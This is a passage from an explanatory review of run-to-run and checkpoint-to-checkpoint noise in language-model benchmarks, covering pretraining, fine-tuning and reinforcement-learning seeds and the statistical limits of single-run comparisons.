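Scores also fluctuate between successive checkpoints within one run. In the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion weights, Heineman and colleagues saw accuracy on one science benchmark range over 1.7 points. They propose measuring noise by the SD of the final checkpoints' scores, which requires no extra training runs. To test this, they trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with a large spread between checkpoints also had a large spread between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for the initial weights and 0.86 for the data order.

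A high correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but the two SDs can still differ in size. Suppose a score consists of the method's mean, a deviation that belongs to the run, with variance σ_r², and a fluctuation between checkpoints, with variance σ_c². If the fluctuations are independent, the average of k checkpoints has a variance of

σ_r² + σ_c²/k.

With σ_r = 0.8 and σ_c = 0.6 points, a single final score has an SD of 1.0, but estimating it from the spread between checkpoints would give only 0.6. Averaging ten checkpoints would reduce the SD from 1.0 to 0.82, and averaging more could not bring it below 0.8.

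Averaging checkpoints helps somewhat. Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million weights to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. Averaging the checkpoints of both raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% when models were ranked by their average score on 30 benchmarks.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) used the spread between checkpoints to judge a technique that briefly trains a model on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training it on real text. Most of their results come from single runs of models with up to 7 billion weights. They call a gain "stable" if its mean over the second half of training exceeds its SD across the checkpoints. A run that does well by chance can easily pass this test, because its advantage may persist from one checkpoint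 to the next.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the same technique on several natural languages, with three runs of each setup, and found unexpectedly large differences between identical runs of models with 154 million weights. One setup brought consistent gains, but the overall results were a mixture of gains and losses.

### Comparing trends over several model sizes

The better evidence from Yamaguchi and colleagues is that the gain recurred in different settings. They compared models with and without the brackets at three sizes and four text mixtures. With the brackets, the average benchmark score was higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, lower in one and the same in one. A sign test that leaves out the tie gives a p-value of 0.01. The comparisons may be less independent than the test assumes, since models of the same size could share a starting point.

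Gao and colleagues' technique likewise improved the average score at all four model sizes, by 0.2 to 1.0 points, and on two further text collections. Six gains out of six have a p-value of 0.03. Each comparison used separately trained models, so this pattern is better evidence about variation between runs than the three repeated endings are. It does not show how large the gain is at any one size.

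Trends also show whether an effect persists in larger models. In the study by Hu and colleagues, applying a looser form of their constraint to one part of the network lowered the loss by 0.0046 at 360 million weights, 0.0011 at 1.3 billion and 0.0007 at 3.1 billion. Testing only the smallest model would have led someone to overestimate the benefit in larger ones. Controlling only the length of each row gave a nearly constant advantage over Muon, a widely used optimizer, of 0.0131, 0.0128 and 0.0120 at the same three sizes.

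A ranking found with small models can disappear in larger ones. In *Three-Phase Transformer*, Abu Ayyash (2026) tested a network that divides its internal signals into N equal parts. One part worked best with 5.5 million weights, but one and three parts were indistinguishable with 123 million weights and three seeds. The larger models were also trained on a different text collection, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

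Some researchers fit a curve to the losses at several sizes and compare the limits that the curves approach. *Pre-training under infinite compute* uses

loss = A / Nᵅ + E,

where N is the number of weights and E is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. Its main curve has four sizes and three unknowns (A, α and E), so the fit itself leaves almost no information about the noise. Over three seeds, the estimates of E varied by at most 0.02. This is small compared with the difference of 0.09 between a single ever larger model (3.43) and the combined predictions of ever more models with 300 million weights (3.34).

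### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can often repeat it. The results can vary widely between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports that the variance in accuracy over five seeds was 0.24 on a set of yes-or-no questions and 18.2 on a task of judging whether one text implies another. Two models with different seeds gave the same answer 95% of the time on average on the first task and 72% on the second.

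The Greek language models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied even more, with an SD of 4.4 points over three seeds. The usual error bar for their 1,000 test questions was ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the matching margin for retraining is 1.96 · 4.4 = 8.6 points. With three runs, the true SD could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per method, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not afford that many runs in either case, and they withdrew five conclusions.

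The score of 68.7 was low partly because that model failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Other properties hardly differed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. A noise estimate for accuracy is therefore of little use for other measurements of the same models.

Repeated fine-tuning does not replace repeated pretraining. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares three pretrained models after fine-tuning each with two seeds. Changing the seed raised the scores by 0.37 to 0.58 points, while models fine-tuned with the same seed differed by at most 0.31. One model came first with both seeds, and the other two swapped places. The comparison shows variation between fine-tuning runs, but each model was pretrained only once.

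### Reinforcement learning for reasoning models

Many recent language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Papers on this stage now sometimes include two or three seeds. The spread was moderate in several of them:

- *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives an SD of 0.3 points for the average of 14 benchmarks, with a model of 9 billion weights.
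- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives at most about 0.5 points on programming problems with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points with 7 billion.
- *MLToolBench* (2026) gives 1.0 point for the success rate of a baseline agent with 35 billion weights that carries out machine-learning tasks.
- *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has two runs, which differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and 4.0 on a set of difficult science questions.

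*Correctness vs Efficiency* suggests, based on its figures, that smaller models are more sensitive to the seed. This evidence is weak because a single pair of SDs from three runs each differs significantly only if one is more than six times the other. The two runs in the last study give an even less precise estimate of the SD, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 32 times the observed value.

Three runs are enough to show a difference when the effect is large. In the study of visual reasoning, the new method gained 3.15 points, with a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65 from a paired t-test. Welch's test on the same six scores gives a narrower interval, 2.4 to 3.9, because the two methods did not tend to score high on the same seeds. In *MLToolBench*, the new method beat the baseline by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of tasks, about 20 times the baseline's SD.

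All the runs in such a comparison usually start from the same model. Their spread shows how much results vary when someone applies the method to that model again, which is what most users of a published model need to know. It does not show whether the method would work equally well on another starting model, or on the same one pretrained with a different seed.

### What a single-run comparison may claim

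As with the blood-cell instrument, one run per method and a large test set are enough to choose between two finished models. A claim about the methods also requires an estimate of the variation between runs, and the paper should state where that estimate comes from and which sources of variation it leaves out.

Even if the researcher knew the SD exactly, two single runs would have to differ by 1.96 · √2 = 2.8 SDs to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 4 SDs, twice the difference that five runs per method can detect. If benchmark accuracy has an SD of one point, a single-run comparison can reliably detect only gains of about four points or more. A smaller gain becomes more credible if it recurs at several model sizes and on several datasets, with new models trained for each.

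A single-run comparison cannot show that a change has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on examples selected for their reasoning structure and another on the same number of random examples. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and they concluded that data selection "does nothing". Their SD was 4.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±12 points for the difference between two single runs. The selection could therefore have helped or hurt by more than any effect they set out to measure.
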